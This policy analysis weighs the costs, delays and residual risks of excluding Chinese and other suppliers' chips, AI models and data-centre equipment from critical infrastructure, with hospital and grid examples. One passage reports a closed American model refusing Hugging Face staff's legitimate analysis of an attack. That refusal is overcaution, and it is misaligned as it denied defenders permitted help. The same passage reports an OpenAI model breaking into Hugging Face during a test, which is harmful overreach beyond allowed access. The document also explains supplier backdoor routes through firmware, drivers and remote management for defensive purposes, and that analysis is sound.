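In October 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart samples of the Chinese 910C chip and found parts from TSMC of Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, cannot easily expand its production of advanced chips because American sanctions limit the equipment it can buy. A country that excludes a foreign brand can therefore still depend on foreign factories.

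### Training on Ascend

Most AI developers have built their tools around CUDA, the software used to program Nvidia's chips. One researcher estimated that moving an established project to Ascend adds at least 50% to its time and cost, according to *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), which summarises a *South China Morning Post* article. A company starting from scratch would pay less because it has nothing to rewrite.

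The best-known failure involved DeepSeek. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent a team of engineers. People in the industry blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

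Large AI models can be trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 Huawei's researchers described training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They reached 30% of the chips' theoretical speed, up from 19% at the start. A year earlier, Meta had reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3 on Nvidia's chips. The comparison is rough because the two models have different designs, but it suggests that buyers should discount Huawei's peak speeds more heavily than Nvidia's. In January 2026 Z.ai released an image generator trained entirely on Ascend, though it was much smaller than a leading language model.

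Since then Chinese chipmakers have gained ground mostly in sales. The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000 (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*, 2026). Nvidia had 34% of the market and Huawei 28% (TechNode, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). In the autumn Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said that Huawei's Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in China, though the company conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

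Nvidia reports almost no sales of such chips in China, so some of the 678,000 in IDC's count presumably arrived through other companies. IDC did not say which models they were, and their total computing power depends heavily on the mix, because one B200 does the work of about 17 H20s.

Chinese chips had passed half of the domestic market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). In November, Reuters still described Nvidia's H200 as having capabilities that no Chinese chip had matched, although Nvidia had moved on to newer generations.

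The 600,000 H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong have a combined peak speed of about 593,000 petaflops. The AI chips that Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 would have a combined peak speed of about 446,000 petaflops if all of them had been 910Cs. By keeping the H200s out, Beijing gave up more computing power than its leading chipmaker supplied in six months. In return, Chinese customers bought more Huawei chips, and those sales help pay for better ones.

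### What a supplier can do after installation

China's complaint about the H20 raises the question of how a chip or server maker could get into equipment after selling it, which matters to any operator, such as an American data centre with Chinese servers. The maker has three main routes.

**Firmware** is the software that runs inside a device. A recent Nvidia chip contains a small processor that starts the chip and manages its power and memory. Nvidia signs the firmware for this processor, and the chip rejects any other version, so operators can't run their own. They can't read the source code either.

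**Drivers** are the programs that let the rest of the server use the chip. They run with very high privileges, so a hostile driver could read or change almost anything in the server's memory. Operators install driver updates regularly because they fix flaws and improve speed.

**Remote management** depends on a separate small computer on the server's main board. Technicians use it to restart a server, replace its firmware or reinstall its software from a distance, even when the main processor is off, so anyone who controls this computer controls the server. In 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in management software from AMI, an American company whose code many server makers use. The flaw let attackers skip the login, and by June CISA had listed it among those that hackers were exploiting. The flaw was accidental and AMI was a trusted supplier, but attackers gained the level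 of access that a hostile supplier would want.

Nvidia has publicly shown that a chip can limit its own performance. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060, a graphics card that detected when it was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved its mining speed. Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for people who play video games. The driver, the chip and its firmware checked one another so that miners could not remove the limit, but weeks later Nvidia accidentally released a driver without it. Because Nvidia had announced the limit, it was not a backdoor. But a supplier could secretly use the same method, which needs no internet connection.

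Tracking is also feasible. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from how long its messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install it, whereas the Chinese regulator described hidden tracking.

Cutting off support is a weaker threat for chips than for mobile networks. An Nvidia H200 chip keeps working without the company's support, and independent workshops in China repair the restricted chips that Nvidia can't service there. One in Shenzhen told Reuters in 2025 that it repaired up to 500 a month. Large clusters still need a steady supply of spares. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faulty chips and chip memory were the most common causes. An operator without replacements would lose capacity gradually over months or years.

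### How far an operator can check

Some protections don't require knowledge of the supplier's code. An AI chip has no internet connection of its own, so it can send data out or receive a shutdown command only through the server and the operator's network. An operator that blocks those connections, keeps the management computers on a separate network and logs all traffic can stop most tracking and remote control. Running new drivers on a few machines first would expose crude sabotage before it spread.

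A hidden function that waits for a date or a particular task is much harder to find, because it needs no signal to trigger it. The failure that accidentally shut down O2's data network was also triggered by a date, when a certificate in Ericsson's software expired.

Nvidia's recent chips can prove cryptographically which firmware they are running, so operators can check that it matches the version Nvidia released. This check would detect firmware altered on the way to the customer, but it can't show whether Nvidia's own version is harmless, which is what Beijing had asked about.

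British inspectors struggled to verify the software installed on Huawei's equipment even though they had its source code. Chinese regulators have published nothing to suggest that they have comparable access to Nvidia's code. The chip itself is even harder to verify. An H200 has 80 billion transistors, and cutting one open to examine its circuits destroys it without showing for certain what is in the next one. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had hidden spy chips on server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. Eight years later, nobody has publicly produced such a board, and outsiders still cannot prove either side right.

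### American power over Chinese equipment

The US government could restrict Chinese equipment in data centres under an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2019. The order lets the Commerce Department block the import, sale or use of information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" if it finds that the technology poses an unacceptable risk. China is on the list of adversaries. The power covers private buyers as well as government agencies, so it reaches much further than the order against DeepSeek.

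The US Commerce Department can act against one company, as it did against Kaspersky in 2024, or regulate a whole class of products. Its main rule for a class of products, issued in January 2025, covers internet-connected cars. It bans Chinese and Russian software starting with model year 2027 and certain hardware starting with model year 2030. The hardware ban starts later because carmakers can change software faster than parts.

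Officials had prepared restrictions on selling Chinese equipment for American data centres. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the Trump administration had shelved them, along with proposed bans on TP-Link's routers and China Telecom's American operations, before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The leaders met in Beijing in May (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026)). It is unclear whether the Commerce Department has revived the data-centre plan.

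An exclusion looks less like an urgent security measure if a government can postpone it for a summit. The same is true of Beijing's limits on Nvidia, which it relaxed when Chinese developers ran short of chips. Both governments may still believe the risk is real but be willing to accept some of it in return for other things.

Narrower American rules remain:

- From December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronics containing chips from three Chinese makers, SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, for their critical systems.
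- From October 2027, the Defense Department may not buy batteries from CATL, BYD and four other Chinese companies.
- The FCC's rules on listed companies' components cover network devices that need its approval.

None of these requires a private data centre to remove anything.

The United States has already tried and abandoned one exclusion of power equipment. An executive order in May 2020 restricted foreign adversaries' equipment for the high-voltage grid, and that December the Energy Department barred utilities that serve critical defence sites from buying certain Chinese equipment. The Biden administration suspended the order on taking office and revoked the department's ban in April 2021.

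### Where other suppliers are scarce

An AI data centre contains much more than chips, and how easily its owner could do without Chinese suppliers varies from part to part.

| Part | Chinese position | Suppliers elsewhere | Software that a supplier might reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | One of several foreign sources | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, Hyosung; long waits | Little, apart from monitoring sensors |
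| Lithium-ion batteries | Over three-quarters of world output | LG, Samsung SDI, SK On, Panasonic | The controller that manages charging |
| Cooling | Many makers | Vertiv, Schneider Electric, Stulz, Carrier, Trane | Controllers and remote monitoring |
| Switches and routers | Huawei and H3C, with little presence in the US | Cisco, Arista, Nvidia, HPE | All traffic that users don't encrypt |
| Optical modules | Includes the largest maker, Innolight | Coherent, Lumentum | A small processor with its own firmware |
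| Circuit boards | Over half of world output | Makers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | None |

Power transformers are scarce whoever makes them. The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would meet about 80% of American demand in 2025 and that the average wait was 128 weeks. Banning even a minor source would lengthen the wait for the rest. Rural carriers replacing Huawei equipment have already lost time competing with data centres for much smaller power units.

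Batteries are the hardest part to replace. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that China made more than three-quarters of the batteries sold worldwide, and its lead is even larger in the cheap, durable type that suits large storage systems. South Korean companies have begun making that type in the US. Data centres can also use lead-acid batteries for backup power, but these are an older technology that takes up more space and wears out sooner.

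Optical modules, which plug into network switches and turn electrical signals into light, receive less attention. A large AI cluster needs many thousands of them. The research firm LightCounting ranked Innolight first among their makers for 2024. A module carries all the traffic on its link, but its small processor has little capacity to analyse that traffic, and operators can encrypt it. A sudden loss of supply is therefore a more realistic danger than spying.

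In December 2023 the American utility Duke Energy disconnected a battery storage system at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. The system, made by the Chinese company CATL, had been switched on earlier that year, and Duke later agreed to replace it. Members of Congress feared that China could use the batteries to interfere with the base's power. CATL replied that the batteries contained only passive parts with no means of communication.

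If that was correct, the danger came from the battery controller, which Duke could have replaced for much less than the cost of replacing the whole system. Lithuania made this distinction when it cut off Chinese remote access to solar inverters but let owners keep the hardware. A Commerce Department rule could do the same by banning Chinese control software and remote connections first, and banning cells and other parts with few suppliers outside China at a later date. The rule would not protect a data centre if China stopped exporting batteries, so the owner would also need spare stock or a second supplier.

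## What the telecom record predicts for AI in critical sectors

Seven exclusions now have enough public documentation to compare, although the EU's is still a proposal and most of the others are unfinished.

| Case | Cost | Time | Risk that remained | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE in small US carriers | $4.98 billion in approved estimates | Nearly four years to the main deadline; 42% of applications complete five weeks later | Old equipment in unfinished networks; hackers entered large carriers through other brands | Available, but with long waits |
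| Huawei in UK mobile networks | Up to £2 billion (forecast) | Almost seven and a half years | BT missed the core deadline; two main radio suppliers left | Seem to work well; never inspected as Huawei was |
| High-risk suppliers in EU networks (proposed) | €10.2–12.9 billion for mobile (Commission); €30–40 billion for all networks (GSMA Intelligence) | Three years, perhaps flexible | One or two major suppliers for some products | GSMA Intelligence expects mobile equipment prices to rise 24% |
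| Kaspersky in federal agencies | Probably small; about 15% of agencies had any | About a year | Its engine inside other brands, until Congress closed the gap | Several competing products |
| DeepSeek in civilian agencies | Probably small; little official use | Immediate, unless an agency seeks an exception | Distilled models; other Chinese models | Closed American models are stronger, open ones weaker |
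| Claude at the Pentagon | Mostly staff time; no public total | 213 days against a limit of 180 | Flaws in the new models | Several American suppliers; no public comparison |
| Nvidia chips in China | About 600,000 H200s held back | Sixteen months so far, with exceptions | Nvidia still had 34% of shipments in early 2026 | Huawei's best 2025 chip was about a fifth slower than the H200 |

Most deadlines slipped, including those for American carriers, BT's core network and the Pentagon. The main exception is BT's 5G radio network, which BT cleared 21 months early under the longest of the seven timetables.

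Governments usually began by naming a brand and later had to deal with its parts inside other companies' products, as with Kaspersky's engine and Huawei's components. DHS tried to avoid this problem by using wider wording for DeepSeek, but nobody can fully enforce that wording.

Hardly anyone checked whether an excluded vendor's replacement was safer. DeepSeek is the exception, because CAISI had compared its models with American ones before DHS issued its order.

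Kaspersky's consumer customers got a new product overnight, while replacing Claude took seven months, although both are software.

The cases also differ in who paid. Small American carriers got public money for replacements, and the FCC (2026) announced in September that it had repaid the $3.08 billion it borrowed for the programme, partly with money from a spectrum auction in June. British operators had to pay for their own replacements. Health and water regulators have no spectrum to sell, so a hospital or water company that had to replace an AI system would probably have to pay for it itself, as the British operators did.

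### Which lessons carry over

| Part | Time to remove | Can the owner find it? | Can an inspector verify removal? | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Hours for a chatbot; six months or more inside a working system | Usually, from network logs and bills | Largely, by checking traffic | Many products from a few developers |
| Local weights | About the same | Yes for copies and light modifications; rarely for distilled models | Only on the machines inspected | Few American or European open models, and weaker ones |
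| Chips | Unfinished after sixteen months in China | Yes | Yes | Very few for training large models |
| Data-centre equipment | Months to years; the average wait for a power transformer was 128 weeks in 2025 | Yes for brands; harder for components | Yes | Several for cooling, few for batteries |

A hosted service is the easiest part to exclude, and excluding it does the most good because the supplier has the most control over it. But a foreign developer can close a customer's account as soon as it hears about the exclusion, whereas a Huawei radio keeps working until a crew takes it down.

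Employees may also be using hosted services that their employer doesn't know about. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study of critical infrastructure organisations, found that unapproved use creates hidden dependencies on outside companies. Some participants thought ordinary procurement checks could manage these dependencies, because they saw the large AI developers as "big trusted vendors". Excluding a vendor could make the problem worse if staff who lose an approved tool switch to an unapproved one on their phones.

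Local weights are the hardest part to remove with certainty and the least urgent. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that a ban can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Their removal is also harder to verify than that of telecom equipment, because an inspector can see that a radio is gone from a mast but can't rule out that someone kept a copy of a file.

The telecom lesson that does apply to model weights is to take inventory before an exclusion order arrives. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) recommends recording the source, version, licence, digital fingerprint, location and owner of every model, including modified ones and those still in testing. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) goes further and counts every organisation that influences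 a system's output, including those that host the model or supply data while it runs.

An exclusion can also affect organisations that it does not legally bind. The DeepSeek order covers only civilian agencies, but experts expect it to influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose, according to The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026). In July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described a campaign of procurement rules, trade-blacklist threats and public pressure on companies. A hospital could therefore lose a model because its software supplier quietly dropped it, leaving the hospital with no official deadline to plan around and no exception to apply for.

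AI chips are as easy to count as radios but have fewer alternative suppliers. Britain replaced Huawei with two companies that already supplied British networks. Western hospitals and utilities probably have few Chinese AI chips to remove, since Huawei sells its AI chips mainly in China, so a Western ban would mostly affect future purchases. A European government that distrusted American chips would need substitutes, as China does, but would have no domestic supplier comparable to Huawei.

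The telecom precedent is most useful for data-centre equipment, which is the closest to telecoms, and it may soon matter there. *US is drafting a ban on Chinese devices in data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was drafting a ban on Chinese-made data-centre devices in August, so an idea it shelved before the May summit has returned in some form. Brookings' *A new risk framework for Chinese technology products and investments* (2026) warns that restricting Chinese transformers, batteries, cooling and power supplies could slow the construction of American AI infrastructure.

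Brookings cites the FCC's ban on imported drones as an example of a ban that came before good substitutes were available. DJI, a Chinese company, has 70% to 90% of the US drone market, and the ban has disrupted the work of utilities and first responders.

### A simple test

An exclusion improves safety only if it removes more risk than it adds. Suppose an operator would otherwise keep a product for H years. The yearly chance of a serious supplier-related incident, such as sabotage, a cut-off or a disastrous update, is r_old with the present supplier and r_new with the replacement. Removal proceeds steadily over T years. The switch itself adds a one-off risk, c, from installation mistakes, missing tools or neglected patches. Then:

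Risk avoided = (r_old − r_new) × (H − T/2) − c

The T/2 term appears because the old product still handles half the work, on average, during removal. Adding up yearly chances overstates the total chance, but only slightly when the yearly chances are low.

The next table uses invented numbers: r_old is 2%, H is five years, T is two years and c is 1.5 percentage points.

| Yearly risk with the replacement (r_new) | Five-year risk without exclusion | Five-year risk with exclusion |
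|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 1.625% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.8% | 10% | 10.7% |

In the last row, the replacement is safer than the old product, but the exclusion still raises total risk because the switch adds 1.5 points, while the better supplier lowers risk by only 0.8 points over the five years.

With a 1% replacement, finishing in one year instead of two saves just another half a point, so hurrying is worthwhile only if it adds less than that to c. British officials made a similar judgement in 2020 when they rejected a faster removal of Huawei.

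The remaining life of the product matters more. The same 1% replacement saves 7.5 points if the operator would have kept the old product for ten years, but only 0.25 points if the operator would have replaced it within two years and removal takes six months. AI models usually have much shorter lives than radios, so a ban on buying new versions may achieve nearly as much as an order to remove the current one.

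Nobody knows the true values of r_old and r_new, so the formula is more useful in reverse, to work out how much riskier the old supplier would have to be. With these values of H, T and c, the answer is 0.375 points a year. Officials may be able to judge whether the difference is that large even if they can't estimate either risk precisely.

The test also covers only one operator at a time. Suppose a country's hospitals are spread evenly across ten models, and an exclusion reduces that to four. By the squared measure used earlier for mobile networks, outages become 2.5 times as bad, even if all the models are equally reliable. A regulator should therefore require a larger safety advantage than a single hospital would.

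### A hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers to draft discharge summaries, and the government orders hospitals to remove Chinese AI.

The hospital would first have to find out what else the order covers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from a coalition that advises the US government, warns that AI often arrives without any review, through firmware updates to medical devices or new features switched on in patient record systems.

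The Council sorts AI tools into four levels of impact, which also indicate how much harm a hospital would suffer from losing one:

- **Low:** tools such as word prediction. Staff would barely notice.
- **Medium:** tools that support a clinician who makes the final decision, like the discharge summaries. Losing one costs time.
- **High:** tools that recommend medication doses or sort patients by urgency. The hospital needs a tested fallback.
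- **Critical:** AI that controls equipment such as ventilators and insulin pumps. The hospital usually can't change the model itself, so it depends on the manufacturer, and a new version may need regulatory approval.

The hospital has to repeat its safety tests on the replacement. To be 95% confident that a new model leaves out an allergy in fewer than one summary in 1,000, the hospital would have to check about 3,000 summaries and find no omissions. At five minutes each, checking them would take clinicians 250 hours for one tool and one type of error. Checking fewer summaries takes less time but leaves more risk in c.

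The Council calls the move to live use "one of the highest-risk periods in the AI lifecycle" and warns that rushing it can harm patients. Its model contract terms would give hospitals at least 12 to 18 months' notice before a supplier retires a product, continued security support during the change and help moving data. The terms are voluntary, but they show that health organisations think they need far more time than the Pentagon allowed for Claude or DHS for DeepSeek.

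Whether the exclusion makes patients safer depends mainly on how the hospital runs the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly risk is 0.5% for the offline model and 3% for the same developer's hosted service. In either case, the hospital would have kept its present system for another three years, but it moves instead to an American model that it runs offline, with a yearly risk of 0.4%. The switch is spread evenly over six months and adds half a percentage point of risk. Over the three years, replacing the hosted service cuts the total risk from 9% to about 2.4%, while replacing the offline model raises it from 1.5% to about 1.7%.

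Small hospitals would often leave the choice of AI model to the company that supplies their record system. That would save them work, but if the company moves all its customers to one new model, a single fault could affect hundreds of hospitals on the same day.

### An electricity grid operator

Wills's *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* reports that the power industry uses AI to analyse operating data, spot faulty equipment, predict maintenance and help operators decide faster. In these uses AI mostly gives advice, so engineers could go back to older methods for a while, provided they have stayed in practice with them. A model that controls equipment directly would be much harder to remove.

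A grid has to run all the time, so there is little opportunity to test a replacement. *SoK* (2026), a paper on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, argues that what matters in practice is how long it takes, after an AI system behaves unsafely, to contain it effectively, switch to a safe fallback or hand over to someone with authority. When a new system fails, operators usually go back to the old one, but an order to remove the old one immediately takes that option away.

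Seasons make this worse, because a model that forecasts demand well in April may fail in a January cold snap, and the operator would find out when it most needed the forecast. A sensible order would let the operator keep the old model, switched off and disconnected, until the new one had been through a summer and a winter.

Switching models also occupies staff who have other security work. In February 2026, CISA ordered civilian agencies to list certain Cisco network systems by the next day and patch two flaws by the day after that (MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026)). Utilities face the same hackers as these agencies. Suppose a small utility has four people who can do this work, and replacing a model occupies two of them for six months. If a similar flaw appears in that time, half the team will be busy removing a product that may never have caused an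 incident.

Neighbouring grid operators help each other by sending power across their borders. If an exclusion leads them all to use the same forecasting model and that model underestimates demand, they could all run short at once. Operators could reduce this danger by using different models, or at least by comparing the shared model's forecast with one from a simpler method.

NERC, which writes the North American grid's supply-chain rules, is tightening them under an order from the federal energy regulator. The planned standards would limit the time between an operator's risk assessment of a supplier and installation, and require the operator to reassess the risk periodically (NERC). Both ideas suit AI well, because a developer can release several new versions between assessment and installation. NERC's *Reliability Guideline* (2025) offers supply-chain contract language for operators to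 use when they buy.

### Alternatives to a blanket exclusion

Proposals for the US range from a ban on Chinese models to common rules for all models. The Atlantic Council calls a categorical ban on Chinese open models "imprudent and short-sighted". Brookings wants the government to identify the specific risk first, then consider the benefits and the full range of remedies, and explain its decision publicly. The main alternatives deal with different risks:

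| Measure | Effect on compromise | Effect on dependence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating the model from the internet and from other systems | Stops it sending data out or receiving commands | A local copy keeps working | It can still give wrong answers |
| Testing | Finds frequent faults and known attacks | None | Misses rare triggers |
| Second supplier | Little | Keeps the service running after a cut-off | Two sets of tests |
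| Limits on sensitive functions only | Removes the risk where harm would be greatest | Same, for those functions | The boundary is hard to hold |
| Contract terms | Little against a hostile supplier | Notice, and help with moving | Courts may not reach a foreign supplier |

Isolation can reduce risk more than exclusion because it is quick. In the earlier example, suppose isolation takes three months, adds 0.3 points of risk and cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 1.2%. The five-year risk falls to 6.4%, compared with 7.5% for exclusion with a 1% replacement. If isolation cuts the yearly risk only to 1.5%, the five-year risk is 7.9% and exclusion is better. Isolation therefore suits a model that summarises notes or reads maintenance records. It does little for a model that controls equipment, because the model needs its connection to the equipment to do its job.

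#### Who should test, and what

Advocates of testing disagree about whether a model's country of origin is a risk in itself. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the US government quickly test Chinese models, publish the results, turn them into standards, and then restrict particular developers or uses. It cites the Kaspersky ban as a precedent. The Commerce Department imposed that ban because Russia could compel the company to cooperate, regardless of how well its software performed. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) would require every capable model, American or Chinese, to pass the same tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. It argues that separate rules for Chinese models would be protectionist.

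A supplier's origin matters most when the supplier keeps access to the product. This supports strict rules for hosted AI services and more reliance on testing for downloaded weights. Common tests would also cover the products that replace excluded ones, which almost none of the telecom exclusions did.

Much of the testing now falls to customers. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Microsoft once announced it had tested DeepSeek's R1 before hosting it, but that its documentation now makes customers responsible for evaluating models it doesn't sell directly. A small hospital can't evaluate models well. The same article estimates that $60 million a year would let CAISI evaluate models regularly. That is about 1% of the approved estimates for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. Money alone would not be enough. CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held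 back the results for months.

#### A second supplier

A second supplier protects against a model's refusal to help as well as a cut-off. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with a closed American model, which refused because it treated their requests as hacking. They then succeeded with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. A hospital responding to a ransomware attack could have the same problem. An open American model might also have worked, but a ban on Chinese models would have removed the one they used.

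Countries other than the US and China have a harder choice. Lawfare notes that relying on American AI is a risk for foreign businesses and that the most available alternatives are Chinese open models. Singapore's national model and K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates both build on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese supply is also uncertain because China has proposed export controls. An operator in such a country gets the most protection by using two models from developers in different countries and running at least one on its own machines.

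#### Limiting sensitive functions and market shares

A government can also limit an exclusion to the systems where a failure would be most serious. The industry analyst Paul Triolo includes a ban limited to critical infrastructure among Washington's legal options, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*. The ban on DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' systems is narrower still and allows exceptions for research and national security if the agency reduces the risk (Emerging Technology Observatory).

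*Test, Standardize, Restrict* objects that the boundary between sensitive and other uses is unstable, because code that a startup writes may later reach a defence contractor. That is a good argument for checking code before it enters a sensitive system, but a weaker one for banning every use of a distrusted model, since buyers have to check code from any source. A hospital regulator could bar such a model from dosing and triage but allow it to sort supply orders.

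Brookings also lists a supplier concentration ceiling among the possible limits on Chinese technology. A regulator could apply one to every supplier, so that no single model ran more than, say, a third of the triage systems in a region. Britain's 35% cap restricted Huawei, a distrusted vendor, but a general ceiling would also restrict the trusted vendor that takes over an excluded company's customers. To enforce it, the regulator would have to know which model runs inside each hospital's software, so hospitals and their suppliers would need to complete their inventories first.
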